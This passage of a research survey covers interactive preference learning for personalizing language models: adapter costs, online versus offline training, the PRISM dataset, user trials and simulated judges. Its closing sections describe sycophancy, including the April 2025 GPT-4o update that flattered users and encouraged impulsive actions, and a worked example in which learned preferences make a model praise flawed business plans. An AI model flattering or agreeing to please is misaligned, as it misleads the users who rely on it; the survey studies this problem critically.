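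Prompts can narrow the choice in a similar way. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) trains a model on comparisons round by round and turns preferences into system prompts. It reports that generating both responses with the same system prompt could make them less diverse, so it writes two different prompts for the same preferences and generates one response with each. A personalized system could do the same and still use what it has learned about the user.

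### What personal weights cost

Seven weights take up 28 bytes at ordinary precision, so CODuel could store the weights for a million students in 28 megabytes. Personal adapters are much larger. *SPRInG* (2026) reports about 6.2 megabytes for one user's adapter, which has thin matrices of rank 8 stored at reduced precision. Zhang and colleagues used rank 32. Adapter size grows in proportion to rank, so a rank-32 adapter on the same layers would take about 25 megabytes, or 25 terabytes for a million users. *User as Engram* (2026) gives a similar figure of 14.2 terabytes for a million personal adapters.

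The size of the base model matters even more. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of its model's size and gives an example in which 500 adapters of 2 gigabytes each fill a terabyte. An adapter adds little work to each response, but the server must keep it in memory or load it when its owner sends a request. Current systems hold thousands of adapters and process requests for different ones together, though they slow down when the adapters differ in size.

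Much of this storage is redundant. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, compared adapters trained separately for different users. Thirty-two directions from one group's adapters accounted for 54–68% of the squared size of the changes in other people's adapters, compared with less than 1% for 32 random directions. Their method, LINEUP, therefore trains a bank of shared components and fits only eight numbers per user, instead of the 4.19 million in a personal adapter. It did better than personal adapters on all six tasks they tried. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) saves less, replacing an adapter of about 4.2 million parameters with a personal prefix of 32,000.

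In the same study, Sui and colleagues measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions helped or hurt on different requests in two tasks. The effects were more similar within one user's requests than between users, but 61–83% of the variation came from differences between requests by the same user. An adapter that changes the weights in the same way for every prompt will therefore help with some of a user's prompts and hurt with others. LINEUP deals with this by adjusting the mix of shared components for each request.

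LINEUP uses eight numbers per user, about as many as PReF estimates from 10 or 20 comparisons. Sui and colleagues fit LINEUP's numbers to records of each user's past activity, but a short series of comparisons could in principle set them too. This would change what the model computes without training a separate adapter for each user.

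## How interactive comparison differs from offline preference datasets

Like the activity records that LINEUP uses, an offline preference dataset requires no new answers from the user, because all the choices are recorded before training starts. Researchers use "online" and "offline" for several distinctions, which complicates comparing such datasets with interactive learning. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call a method online if it trains on responses from the current policy, even if nobody answers a question during training. Pădurean and colleagues classify UserAlign as online because it questions the user, even though its responses come from a pool that the model wrote beforehand.

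### Responses, timing and people

Methods can differ in where the responses come from, in whether the choices exist before training or arrive in rounds, and in whether one person or many people made them. Each can vary without the others:

| Method | Source of the responses | Timing of the choices | Whose choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | A stored dataset, often from other models | All before training | Many people's |
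| Iterative DPO | The current policy, again in each round | In rounds | Many people's, often through a model of their preferences |
| Per-user offline dataset | Stored responses from any source | All before training | One person's |
| UserAlign | A pool that the unmodified model writes once | In rounds | One person's |
| MPG-DPO | The current policy, again in each round | In rounds | One person's (a language model's in the tests) |

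*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version of iterative DPO in which developers first fit a preference model to stored comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and the worst, and a DPO update follows. The preference model supplies new labels every round, but all the human comparisons were collected before the first round. Some developers collect new human comparisons as training continues. According to *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude models learned from human comparisons collected in weekly batches.

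Per-user offline datasets are rare. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn much from. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that ranked pairs are seldom available for personalized writing, and that pairs built from other users' data or generated automatically are noisy. For example, a developer might treat an email the user wrote as preferred and somebody else's as rejected. A model trained on such pairs could learn little more than to copy the user's sign-off. The training loss would then fall while the emails got no better or even worse.

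### What a dataset leaves out

Suppose a dataset holds 200 of one user's choices between answers to finance questions, and every answer is at least five paragraphs long. The choices may show a good deal about the user's taste in tone and examples, but they show almost nothing about brevity when the two answers being compared are about equally long. An interactive system can have the model write a two-sentence answer, show it beside a long one, and learn something about the user's taste for brevity from a single choice.

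*Coverage* is how well the stored responses include the kind that a good policy would give. Suppose the model that wrote the responses gives a short answer once in a hundred times. If it writes the two responses in a pair independently, about 2% of pairs compare a short answer with a long one. A user who judges 20 pairs has only a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one such comparison. A pooled dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 2,000 of them, so poor coverage is a more serious problem for a small personal dataset.

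Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, give a formula for this. With n stored comparisons, the reward of the learned policy falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to

κ √(log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies to choose from, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and κ grows as the dataset covers the best policy less well. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, so more data from the same source is a slow remedy for a large κ. For online learning with deliberate exploration, the corresponding coefficient depends on the set of available policies and not on any dataset.

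The exploration has to be deliberate because new responses from the same model can have the same gap. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about online preference optimization in general. In the example above, a fresh pool of eight responses would include a short answer only 8% of the time. Of the methods described earlier, UserAlign addresses this by prompting for varied responses, and PReF by writing a pair to specification. XPO adds a bonus to the DPO loss that favours responses the policy has rarely produced. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of MPG-DPO, XPO's win rates were within about a point of plain online DPO's, so the bonus made little difference there.

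A stored dataset also becomes less relevant as the policy changes. Suppose the policy gives responses P and Q a probability of 10% each, and the dataset records that the user preferred P. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of their probabilities changes, so raising P to 40% with Q unchanged reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering P to 4% and Q to 1%. In the second case, 15 percentage points of probability move to responses that nobody has judged. Tang and colleagues similarly observed that the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all their training runs, most clearly in offline training. New pairs from the current policy would let the user judge the responses that had become more likely.

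### Evidence on fresh responses

To test the effect of stopping feedback early, Christiano and colleagues (2017) collected all the comparisons at the start of training and then let the agent maximise the fitted reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The early clips probably contained few such rallies, so people had little chance to mark them as bad. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. However, their test changed two things at once, because people stopped giving feedback and the clips no longer came from the latest agent.

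Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods that used the same loss and differed only in the source of the responses. A larger model with 11 billion parameters was used in place of human raters, both to label a stored set of response pairs and to judge the results. The offline method trained on the stored pairs. In the online method, the current policy wrote new pairs, which were labelled by a preference model fitted to the stored ones, so neither method received new labels from the larger model during training. On all four datasets, which covered summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, the online method generally produced better responses for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Its best results were also better, especially for summaries and helpfulness.

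To test whether better coverage explains the advantage of online over offline training, researchers saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the original dataset, except on chat, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm. A pair therefore seems to be most useful while the policy is still close to the version that generated it.

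When Tang and colleagues built a dataset of high-quality responses from fully trained online policies, offline training on it improved the starting model only slightly. Training on responses close to what the starting model would write worked better. One reason may be that comparing two excellent answers does little to correct the mistakes of a model that wouldn't write either of them.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai found another partial explanation in the preference model. In their tests, a separate model that outputs a single score judged new responses more accurately than the policy's own probabilities, which ordinary DPO uses, even though both started from the same network and learned from the same data. Their method, DP3O, brings this benefit to offline training. It keeps the stored pairs but trains the policy partly on the preference model's estimated probabilities, such as a 70% chance that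 the first response is better, instead of only on which response won.

They compared the methods on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt. The win rates below are averages over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset:

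| Method | Training time | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.92 hours | 63% | 49% | 38% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 68% | 60% | 40% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 hours | 73% | 54% | 11% |

With correct labels, iterative DPO scored highest, but only after its third round. After two rounds it scored 62%, slightly below ordinary DPO. DP3O scored about halfway between ordinary DPO and the final iterative DPO result, and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. The paper calls DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, although iterative DPO scored nearly five points higher in this test.

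With noisy labels, iterative DPO lost its lead. At 45% label noise, its win rate fell in every round, from 19% to 13% to 11%. The preference model had learned from nearly random labels, and each round trained the policy on the new responses that this model rated highest, without any new evidence about which responses were better. A system that collects new comparisons from the user in each round could detect such an error.

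Improvement also depends on which fresh responses are compared. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model over several rounds, using a reward model instead of human annotators to label pairs of responses. When they labelled random pairs of fresh responses, further rounds brought little or no improvement. The model kept improving when they labelled the pairs for which it predicted the smallest gap in reward.

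None of these experiments adapted a model to one person. The language-model experiments used a single artificial judge, and the 2017 work taught agents tasks with an agreed goal. The experiments support the claim that a policy learns better from its own recent responses if the labels are reliable, but they don't establish how many questions to ask a new user. They are most relevant to methods like MPG-DPO, which keep changing the policy. UserAlign and CODuel don't keep changing it, so the case for them depends more on choosing informative pairs and learning what the user likes.

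### What a fixed dataset makes easier

Offline training doesn't have to wait for answers. Collecting labels in rounds is slow and expensive, and Yang and colleagues point out that the labels may be inconsistent if different annotators work on different batches. With a fixed dataset, researchers can also run two methods on the same choices and attribute any difference in the results to the methods. Two interactive methods usually select different comparisons after the first round, so they no longer learn from the same data. Puech and colleagues partly avoided this problem by storing their simulated students' choice probabilities for every possible pair, but nobody can collect those probabilities for a real person.

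Developers can check an offline dataset for mistakes, private details and signs of tampering before a model learns from it, and can ask several annotators to judge a doubtful pair again. In an interactive session, a wrong click affects the next pair immediately. A new user of a model trained offline gets its full benefit from the first prompt, without having to compare responses first, so Pădurean and colleagues describe offline methods as placing less load on users.

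A large dataset also makes it easier to protect the privacy of the people who made the choices. Weng and colleagues study a technique that randomly flips some of the recorded choices, so that no single record reliably reveals what somebody preferred. At a privacy setting of ε = 1, it flips 27% of them. According to their formula, this multiplies the error by about 2.2, so reaching the original accuracy takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons. A developer with 100,000 comparisons might accept this, but a user who would otherwise answer ten questions would have to answer 47.

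### PRISM, a dataset that records who chose

Most preference datasets provide little or no information about who made each choice, so researchers can't use them to study one person's taste. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to the participant's pseudonymous ID and profile. It covers 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model. Most then held two conversations on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community or country.

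In the first turn of a conversation, up to four models answered the participant's prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Each set of ratings can be turned into response pairs and also shows how much better the participant found one answer than another. The dataset has about 18 such sets per participant.

Each participant's survey and ratings share an ID, so researchers can compare what people say they want with what they choose. Kirk and colleagues asked about qualities such as factuality and creativity in the survey, then asked about them again after each conversation as reasons for preferring a model. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated, though Kirk and colleagues caution that the topic, the model or the task design may have contributed.

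PRISM also has a large gap in coverage because the researchers instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, to reduce fatigue and to stop length from influencing the ratings. The dataset therefore can't show whether a participant would have preferred five paragraphs on compound interest to two sentences. All the conversations are also in English.

The later turns of each conversation are partly interactive, because the model that a person rated highest in the first turn wrote both responses in every later turn. A comparison of the models' average ratings in those turns would therefore include, for each model, only ratings from people who had already preferred it.

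### Why interactive logs are hard to reuse

In an interactive session, the system chooses each pair based on the user's earlier answers. The log is therefore not a random sample of the comparisons the user could have made, and even simple statistics computed from it can mislead.

Suppose a system compares an explanation that uses an analogy with a plain one, and the user likes both equally. If the analogy loses, the system drops it. If it wins, the system tries it once more and then stops. Half of such logs will contain a single loss, a quarter two wins, and a quarter a win and a loss. The user would choose the analogy half the time, but it wins only 37.5% of the comparisons in a log on average, because the system never follows a first loss with another comparison that could offset it.

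Estimates of a preference vector can be more reliable. The system chooses each pair using only earlier answers, so the user's chance of picking each response in that pair is the same as if the pair had been chosen at random. If the Bradley-Terry model and the features are right, maximum likelihood can still recover the weights that the pairs test. Weng and colleagues prove an error bound for maximum likelihood that allows each pair to depend on earlier answers, but the bound applies only to pairs like those the system selected. If the model of the user's choices is wrong, the fitted vector also depends on which pairs are in the log, as described in the discussion of Bradley-Terry.

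Using a log to test another model is riskier. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, which make 28 possible pairs. It predicted the judge's choice correctly on 63% of the pairs with the largest predicted gap, but on only 55% of those with the smallest. An active learner mostly collects pairs with small predicted gaps, so a developer who used its log as a test set would underestimate how well the model predicts the user's choices on typical pairs.

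Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected. This works only if every relevant pair had some chance of being selected. UserAlign picks its pairs by a fixed rule and always includes the current favourite, so a comparison between two unpromising responses may have had no chance, and weighting cannot correct for its absence. A system could reserve a few rounds for random pairs and record how it selected each pair. This would make the log more useful to later researchers, but the user would have to answer some questions that are less useful to the system.

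Logged comparisons can also be less useful for training a new policy, as Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset illustrates. The pairs were useful at the time to the policy that generated them. A new policy may make different mistakes, and the log may contain no comparison that corrects them.

### Dividing the work

Some systems, such as PReF, learn what people have in common from stored data and ask the new user only about the rest.

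The stored data has to be relevant to the new user. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that starting an online learner with offline data usually reduces regret only slightly if the method ignores the data's quality. Suppose 100 stored choices come from people who picked the briefer answer half the time, and a new user picks it in nine of their first ten comparisons. If every choice counts equally, the estimated chance that this user picks the briefer answer is 54%. If each stored choice counts a tenth as much as one of the user's own, the estimate is 70%. The stored choices still help steady a first guess, but the system has to learn how much weight to give them.

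*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) combines stored comparisons from many users with new pairs that it selects actively. Its experiments used a fifth of the data for the offline phase, followed by 500 rounds of active selection. That many rounds may suit a service that collects choices over months, but is far too many for one sitting.

MPG-DPO also uses stored data. Zhang and colleagues took the response pairs for the initial preference cone from UltraFeedback, but the simulated user chose between them, so a real user would have to judge those pairs before the first interactive round.

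Asking a new user questions can't fill every gap in the stored data. A system that learned its base rewards only from PRISM's responses would never have seen a 500-word answer. It could show such answers to a new user, but it might lack any feature that separates a good long answer from a padded one. Asking that user more questions wouldn't supply a missing feature, so the developers would first have to collect comparisons of longer answers from several people.

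## Results with real and simulated users

Most results so far come from simulated users, who can answer hundreds of questions at little cost. PReF and UserAlign were also tested with people, who chose between an adapted response and a model's default one.

### New questions for 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and showed each of them 30 prompts with two responses per prompt. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's preference vector. The other 15 prompts were random, and each came with GPT-4o's default response and a personalized revision of it. No prompt appeared twice, so PReF had to apply what it learned from the first 15 to new prompts. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts, and they had the option of choosing neither response, which counted as a tie. The personalized responses had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence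 interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, which is consistent with the differences between volunteers: some preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If a third of them had always preferred it and the rest had chosen at random, the average would also have been 67%. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base rewards, which PReF had learned from seven pairs of opposed traits, may not have captured what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

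The trial doesn't separate the effect of personalization from the effect of revision. A second draft may be better than the first for most readers, whatever their preference vectors. Showing volunteers some revisions that PReF had picked for somebody else would have separated the two effects. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so their tastes may be more alike than those of the public.

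### One question for 960 paid participants

Pădurean and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 960 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant got one prompt, either a question about food, such as what to cook for dinner, or a request for a picture. Half compared pairs of responses that UserAlign selected, and half compared random pairs. Separately, half answered by their own taste, and half played a persona from a short description. These three splits made eight groups of 120.

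Afterwards, each participant compared the model's default response with three others: the method's choice at the end of the questioning, its choice halfway through, and a random candidate from the pool. These are the win rates against the default:

| Task | Comparisons | Random candidate | After random pairs | After UserAlign's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
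| Food, own taste | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Food, persona | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Images, persona | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Asking users for comparisons improved results much more than choosing the pairs carefully did. For food questions, where participants chose by their own taste, comparing ten random pairs raised the win rate by 33 points over a random candidate, and using UserAlign to select the pairs added another 9. For images, UserAlign's selection added only 3 points after 20 comparisons.

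Each group had 120 people, so each of these gaps between the two methods has a standard error of about 5 points, and chance could explain most of them individually. Averaged over the four pairs of groups at the end of questioning, UserAlign's advantage is 7.9 points, with a standard error of 2.4. Chance is unlikely to explain that, so selection probably helps both simulated users and real people, though its benefit to real people is modest.

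Part of every win rate in the last two columns may come from familiarity. By the final test, participants had often seen the selected response several times and had picked it over others, while the default response was probably new to them. Some may have chosen the selected response again to be consistent. This would favour UserAlign in particular, because every pair it shows includes the response it currently rates best.

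The UserAlign trial also tests only one prompt at a time. It shows that a few comparisons can find a dinner suggestion the user likes, but not whether they help with the user's next question. PReF's smaller trial is better evidence on this, although it lacks the random-candidate group that makes the UserAlign results easier to interpret. The two trials' win rates can't be compared directly because the tasks, baselines and participants differed.

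### An assistant that decides when to speak

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that offers reminders and suggestions without being asked. It has to judge when to interrupt, how much to do on its own and how to phrase what it offers. They trained it on the interactions of 1,000 simulated people, then let it adapt to each user by shifting the model's internal activations.

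Thirty-four participants each read ten short illustrated scenes and chose between a response from the personalized assistant and one from an ordinary assistant, shown in random order. They picked the personalized one 62% of the time. But the researchers had prepared the scenes and responses in advance and did not adapt the responses to the people judging them, so the 62% measures whether the trained assistant behaves more acceptably in general. Xuan and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive. They calculated that 34 people would be enough to detect a preference of about 74%, well above the 62% they found.

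The same people then took part in an adaptation study, which did use their own feedback. Each went through ten scenes set at different times of day, rated the assistant's behaviour after each one, and could add comments. The assistant adapted after every round for one group, never for another, and only on odd-numbered rounds for a third, mixed group. The adaptive group gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and overall satisfaction, and the mixed group's ratings generally fell between those of the other two. Several people in the mixed group could tell which rounds reflected their feedback.

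With 11 or 12 people per group, the differences are only suggestive. The assistant also learned from ratings and comments instead of comparisons, so the study is better evidence for adapting to feedback in general than for learning from repeated comparisons. The participants went through all ten interactions directly after the first study, although Xuan and colleagues call the interactions multi-session.

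*PRISM-X* (2026) tests models fine-tuned for personalization with both human and simulated users. In each of four subject areas, the human participants talked to four models at once for two minutes, then ranked them once by preference and once by how personalized they felt. The two rankings can differ, since a model that keeps mentioning a user's job may feel very personal without giving better answers. A win rate alone would not show whether a participant was responding to the personal feel or to the quality of the answers.

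### Do simulated users choose as people would?

In the UserAlign experiments, both people and simulated users judged dinner suggestions and pictures. For food, after ten random pairs, the selected suggestion beat the default 89% of the time with simulated users and 77% with people judging by their own taste. For images, after 20 random pairs, the win rates were 77% with simulated users and 79% with people. The simulated win rate was too high for food but close for images, so no single correction would turn simulated win rates into human ones.

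UserAlign's final win rates were higher for participants who played a persona than for those who used their own taste, by 3 points on food and 8 points on images, though neither difference is large compared with its margin of error. A written persona gives a person one or two clear criteria, while someone choosing their own dinner may also consider what is in the fridge or what they ate yesterday. Simulated users have only the description, so they may be easier to learn from than real ones.

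Puech and colleagues checked the simulated students in their tutoring benchmark more directly. Two of the researchers read the same student profiles, questions and pairs of answers as the judge, the language model that simulates the students. On 204 comparisons, each researcher picked the answer they thought the student would prefer, without seeing the judge's choice. The judge's choices matched one researcher's 74.0% of the time and the other's 73.0% of the time, while the two researchers' choices matched each other 69.6% of the time. The judge's average agreement with the researchers was therefore 3.9 percentage points higher than their agreement with each other, but the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +10.0, so the difference could be zero.

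The judge was also most confident where people found the choice easiest. The researchers agreed with each other on 82% of the comparisons where the judge's confidence was at its maximum of 90%, and on 55% where it was below 70%. But the judge was overconfident when its confidence was between 70% and 90%. Its confidence averaged 80% on these comparisons, while the researchers picked its preferred response only 66% of the time.

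This check shows that the model reads a student profile about as well as another careful reader does, but not that real students of that kind would make the same choices. Neither researcher was a student of the kind described, and one of them had written the profiles. The researchers and the model were all guessing from the same paragraph, so they could agree with one another and all be wrong about the student.

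The profiles also state preferences more clearly than people usually can. One describes a history student who learns by being asked what an idea means, and on 97% of this student's questions the judge prefers the persona that teaches by asking questions. A real history student might like the idea of being asked questions but still choose the finished explanation late at night.

Using a larger model as the judge made little difference. Averaged over the two researchers, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them 74.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 74.0%. This may mean that the profiles don't settle the remaining cases. Models may also share habits of judgment that people lack. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, picked the same answer as the original judge on 81% of these comparisons, more often than the two researchers agreed with each other.

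### When the simulated user changes

Even so, the choice of judge affects how useful personalization appears to be. Puech and colleagues repeated the tutoring tests with Jev playing the students. CODuel, their method that learns from earlier students, still did best among the methods they compared. But a rule that showed every student the same two teaching styles also did much better than before. The table gives the share of random pairs' excess regret that each removed:

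| Students | Original judge: same pair for all | Original judge: CODuel | Jev: same pair for all | Jev: CODuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight profiles | 5% | 48% | 17% | 59% |
| Trait combinations | 17% | 44% | 47% | 55% |
| Traits and quirks | 22% | 46% | 29% | 53% |

For students with different trait combinations, CODuel's lead over the fixed pair fell from 27 points to 8. The students' written profiles were identical in both tests, but Jev's choices varied less from student to student. CODuel's figures also reflect a change in the model that rates how well each style fits a question. The fixed pair doesn't use those ratings, so its improvement comes from the judge.

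Xuan and colleagues found even larger shifts when they tested one trained assistant with three simulated users. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| Model playing the user | Interruptions judged correctly | Quality of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 also helped create the assistant's training data, which probably explains the first row. With Llama as the user, the assistant's timing was wrong more often than right, yet it received the highest quality score. The two measures cover different moments, since quality is scored only when the assistant speaks. Xuan and colleagues conclude that simulated scores are useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions but don't estimate quality for real users.

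The ranking of two methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them, particularly if the ranking holds with several simulated users. For instance, UserAlign beat random pairs with both simulated and real users, although the win rates differed.

### The order of the two responses

A win rate can reflect the order of the responses as well as preferences between them. Puech and colleagues measured this order effect in the model that simulates their students. Between two answers that were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, the model would pick the first 56% to 62% of the time, depending on the group of students (a bias of 0.24 to 0.48 on the logistic scale). Changing which answer was labelled A had a smaller effect.

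These figures describe one language model, and people may lean more, less or the other way, but researchers still have to guard against this bias in a trial. If participants leaned towards the first response by 0.4 and the researchers always put the personalized response first, a personalized response no better than the default would win 60% of the time. Random order removes nearly all of this distortion. With the same lean, a response that should win 73% of the time would win 80% when it came first and 64% when it came second, which averages 72%.

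The learning phase needs the same protection, and randomizing is less reliable there because one user answers so few questions. In ten comparisons between a brief and a long response, there is an 11% chance that one of the two will come first at least eight times. If so, the system could mistake a habit of clicking on the first response for a taste in length. It can balance the order on purpose, or add the lean to the formula as one more quantity to estimate:

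P(user picks the first response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · z + b)))

Here b is the bias towards the first response, and θ · z is the score gap, as before. A system with many users can estimate an average b from all of them, so it doesn't have to ask new users extra questions.

Balancing corrects only a constant bias. The judge in the tutoring tests sometimes reversed its preference when the two answers were swapped, by more than a constant bias would explain. Its scores for the two orders correlated at 0.65 to 0.72, compared with about 0.9 for the two ways of labelling the answers. Showing a pair in both orders reveals these reversals, but the user then has to judge the same pair twice.

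### Preferences that change

PReF and UserAlign tested their estimates directly after the learning phase. Their win rates show that an estimate of a user's preferences still holds a few minutes later, but not whether it would hold the next month or when the user moved from choosing dinner to preparing for an exam.

Preferences can depend on the task even within a single tutoring session. Puech and colleagues found that lasting differences between their simulated students accounted for 30% to 50% of the variation in how much the six teaching styles appealed to them, while changes from one question to the next accounted for 41% to 57%. Some of the variation between questions comes from the judge's inconsistency about order. Even so, a student's average taste only partly determines which answer they will prefer.

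Changes in a user's preferences over time cause a different problem, because old choices can outweigh new ones. Suppose a user has compared a brief and a long response 50 times and picked the brief one 40 times. Then they start a course and want long responses, which they now pick four times out of five. If the system weights all choices equally, it will take about 50 more comparisons for the long responses to catch up with the brief ones. If it reduces the weight of every stored choice by 10% whenever a new one arrives, its estimate will favour long responses after about seven.

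Forgetting discards useful evidence when a user's tastes are stable. At that rate, however many answers a user gives, the estimate never uses more evidence than about 19 equally weighted answers would provide. A slower rate keeps more evidence but takes longer to adjust when tastes change. The right rate depends on how often people's tastes change, which a single-session trial can't measure.

In Xuan and colleagues' assistant, an adjustment fades when recent feedback no longer supports it. In a simulation of 500 interactions per user, the quality of the assistant's behaviour fluctuated but did not steadily decline. The simulation checked stability but did not test how quickly the assistant follows a user who has changed their mind. CODuel assumes that preferences stay fixed throughout a session, and Puech and colleagues offer no guarantee for when they don't.

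### What users choose and what helps them

Puech and colleagues, citing research on learning, caution that their benchmark has a limit: the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. For example, a student who asks how to solve an equation may prefer the full solution but learn more from a hint and a request to try the next line. The researchers did not measure real students' satisfaction or what anyone learned.

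More comparisons don't solve this problem, because they make the estimate of what the student prefers more accurate, and the system then gets better at avoiding hints. Regret in the tutoring tests measures the distance from the answer the student would like best, so a tutor that taught nothing could also have low regret if students enjoyed its answers.

The same thing can happen with agreement. Suppose a user shows a model several business plans, each with a flaw. One response in each pair praises the plan and the other points out the flaw, and the user picks the praise three times out of four, a moderate preference equal to a score gap of 1.1. A system that always returns the highest-scoring response will then praise every plan. A system that trains the policy with a drift penalty would be less extreme. If the original model praised half of the plans, training on this reward would raise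 the share to 75% with a penalty strength β of 1, and to 90% with a β of 0.5.

The user in this example chose criticism a quarter of the time, perhaps for the plans that mattered most. Unless the features describe how those plans differed from the rest, the system can't limit criticism to the times the user wants it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind on a large scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree with users. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

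Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. Its tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy and released the update. The favourable user trials are most relevant here because a win rate also measures what users prefer.

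OpenAI, however, pooled ratings from many people to change one model for everybody, including users who had never rated anything and users who disliked flattery. In interactive preference learning, someone who keeps choosing frank criticism should get more of it. The change is also simpler to undo, because a developer could reset one user's preference vector without changing the model, whereas OpenAI had to replace the model for all its users.

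Personal adaptation makes flattery harder to notice, though. Testers could find it in GPT-4o by talking to the model, because everyone had the same one. A flattering response that depends on one person's preference vector appears only when the system uses that vector, so testers would have to try many different vectors, including extreme ones, to find it.

### Does personalization increase agreement?

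Recent studies have looked at systems that give a model a description of the user or a record of past conversations. OpenAI also reported that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles, which summarize what a model has learned about a user, were associated with more agreement in several models. It also found that context with more information about the user made models more likely to adopt the user's point of view. However, memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building them, and user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1.

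*OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three forms of the problem in assistants with memory. A model may accept a false claim, confirm a memory that isn't in its records, or go along with an exaggerated statement of the user's values. The benchmark includes questions designed to invite each form. For example, a keen runner might say that stretching prevents all injuries and ask for a routine. A preference vector holds no memories, so the second form matters less for the methods described here. But a system could learn the first and third from comparisons if the user kept choosing responses that accepted false claims or exaggerated statements of their values.

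*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests whether it matters whose profile a model has. The model answers a question designed to invite agreement under three conditions: with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If both profiles raised agreement equally, the cause would be the presence of any profile, but if only the user's own profile raised it, the model would be responding to who the user is.

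None of these three studies tests preferences learned from comparisons, and a written profile may affect a model differently from a list of weights. But the same design would work for PReF or CODuel. A developer could have the system answer the same questions with the user's own preference vector, with another user's and with none, and count how often it accepts a false claim in each case. Using another user's vector would also provide the comparison missing from PReF's trial, which did not include revisions selected for somebody else.

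### Proposed remedies

Puech and colleagues recommend two changes, neither of which they tested. The first is to combine students' choices with measures of what they learn. A tutor could, for example, set a short quiz the next day and give less weight to a style that students like but learn little from. This addresses the problem most directly, but quiz results arrive late and depend on much besides the style of one answer. The second is to let students see which persona is teaching them and change it. This would help a student who notices that the tutor has stopped asking questions, but not one who prefers a tutor that doesn't ask them.

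*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* advises developers to go beyond having models mirror a user's preferences and values. In a political discussion, for example, a model should recognize the user's view and bring in other perspectives where appropriate. The advice is based on the finding that models commonly personalize by mirroring, which often turns into sycophancy. Mirroring is therefore a likely cause of sycophancy, but the finding doesn't show that adding other perspectives would fix the problem or that users would tolerate them.

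After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. Sycophancy evaluations of a personalized system would need to cover the adapted responses as well as the base model.

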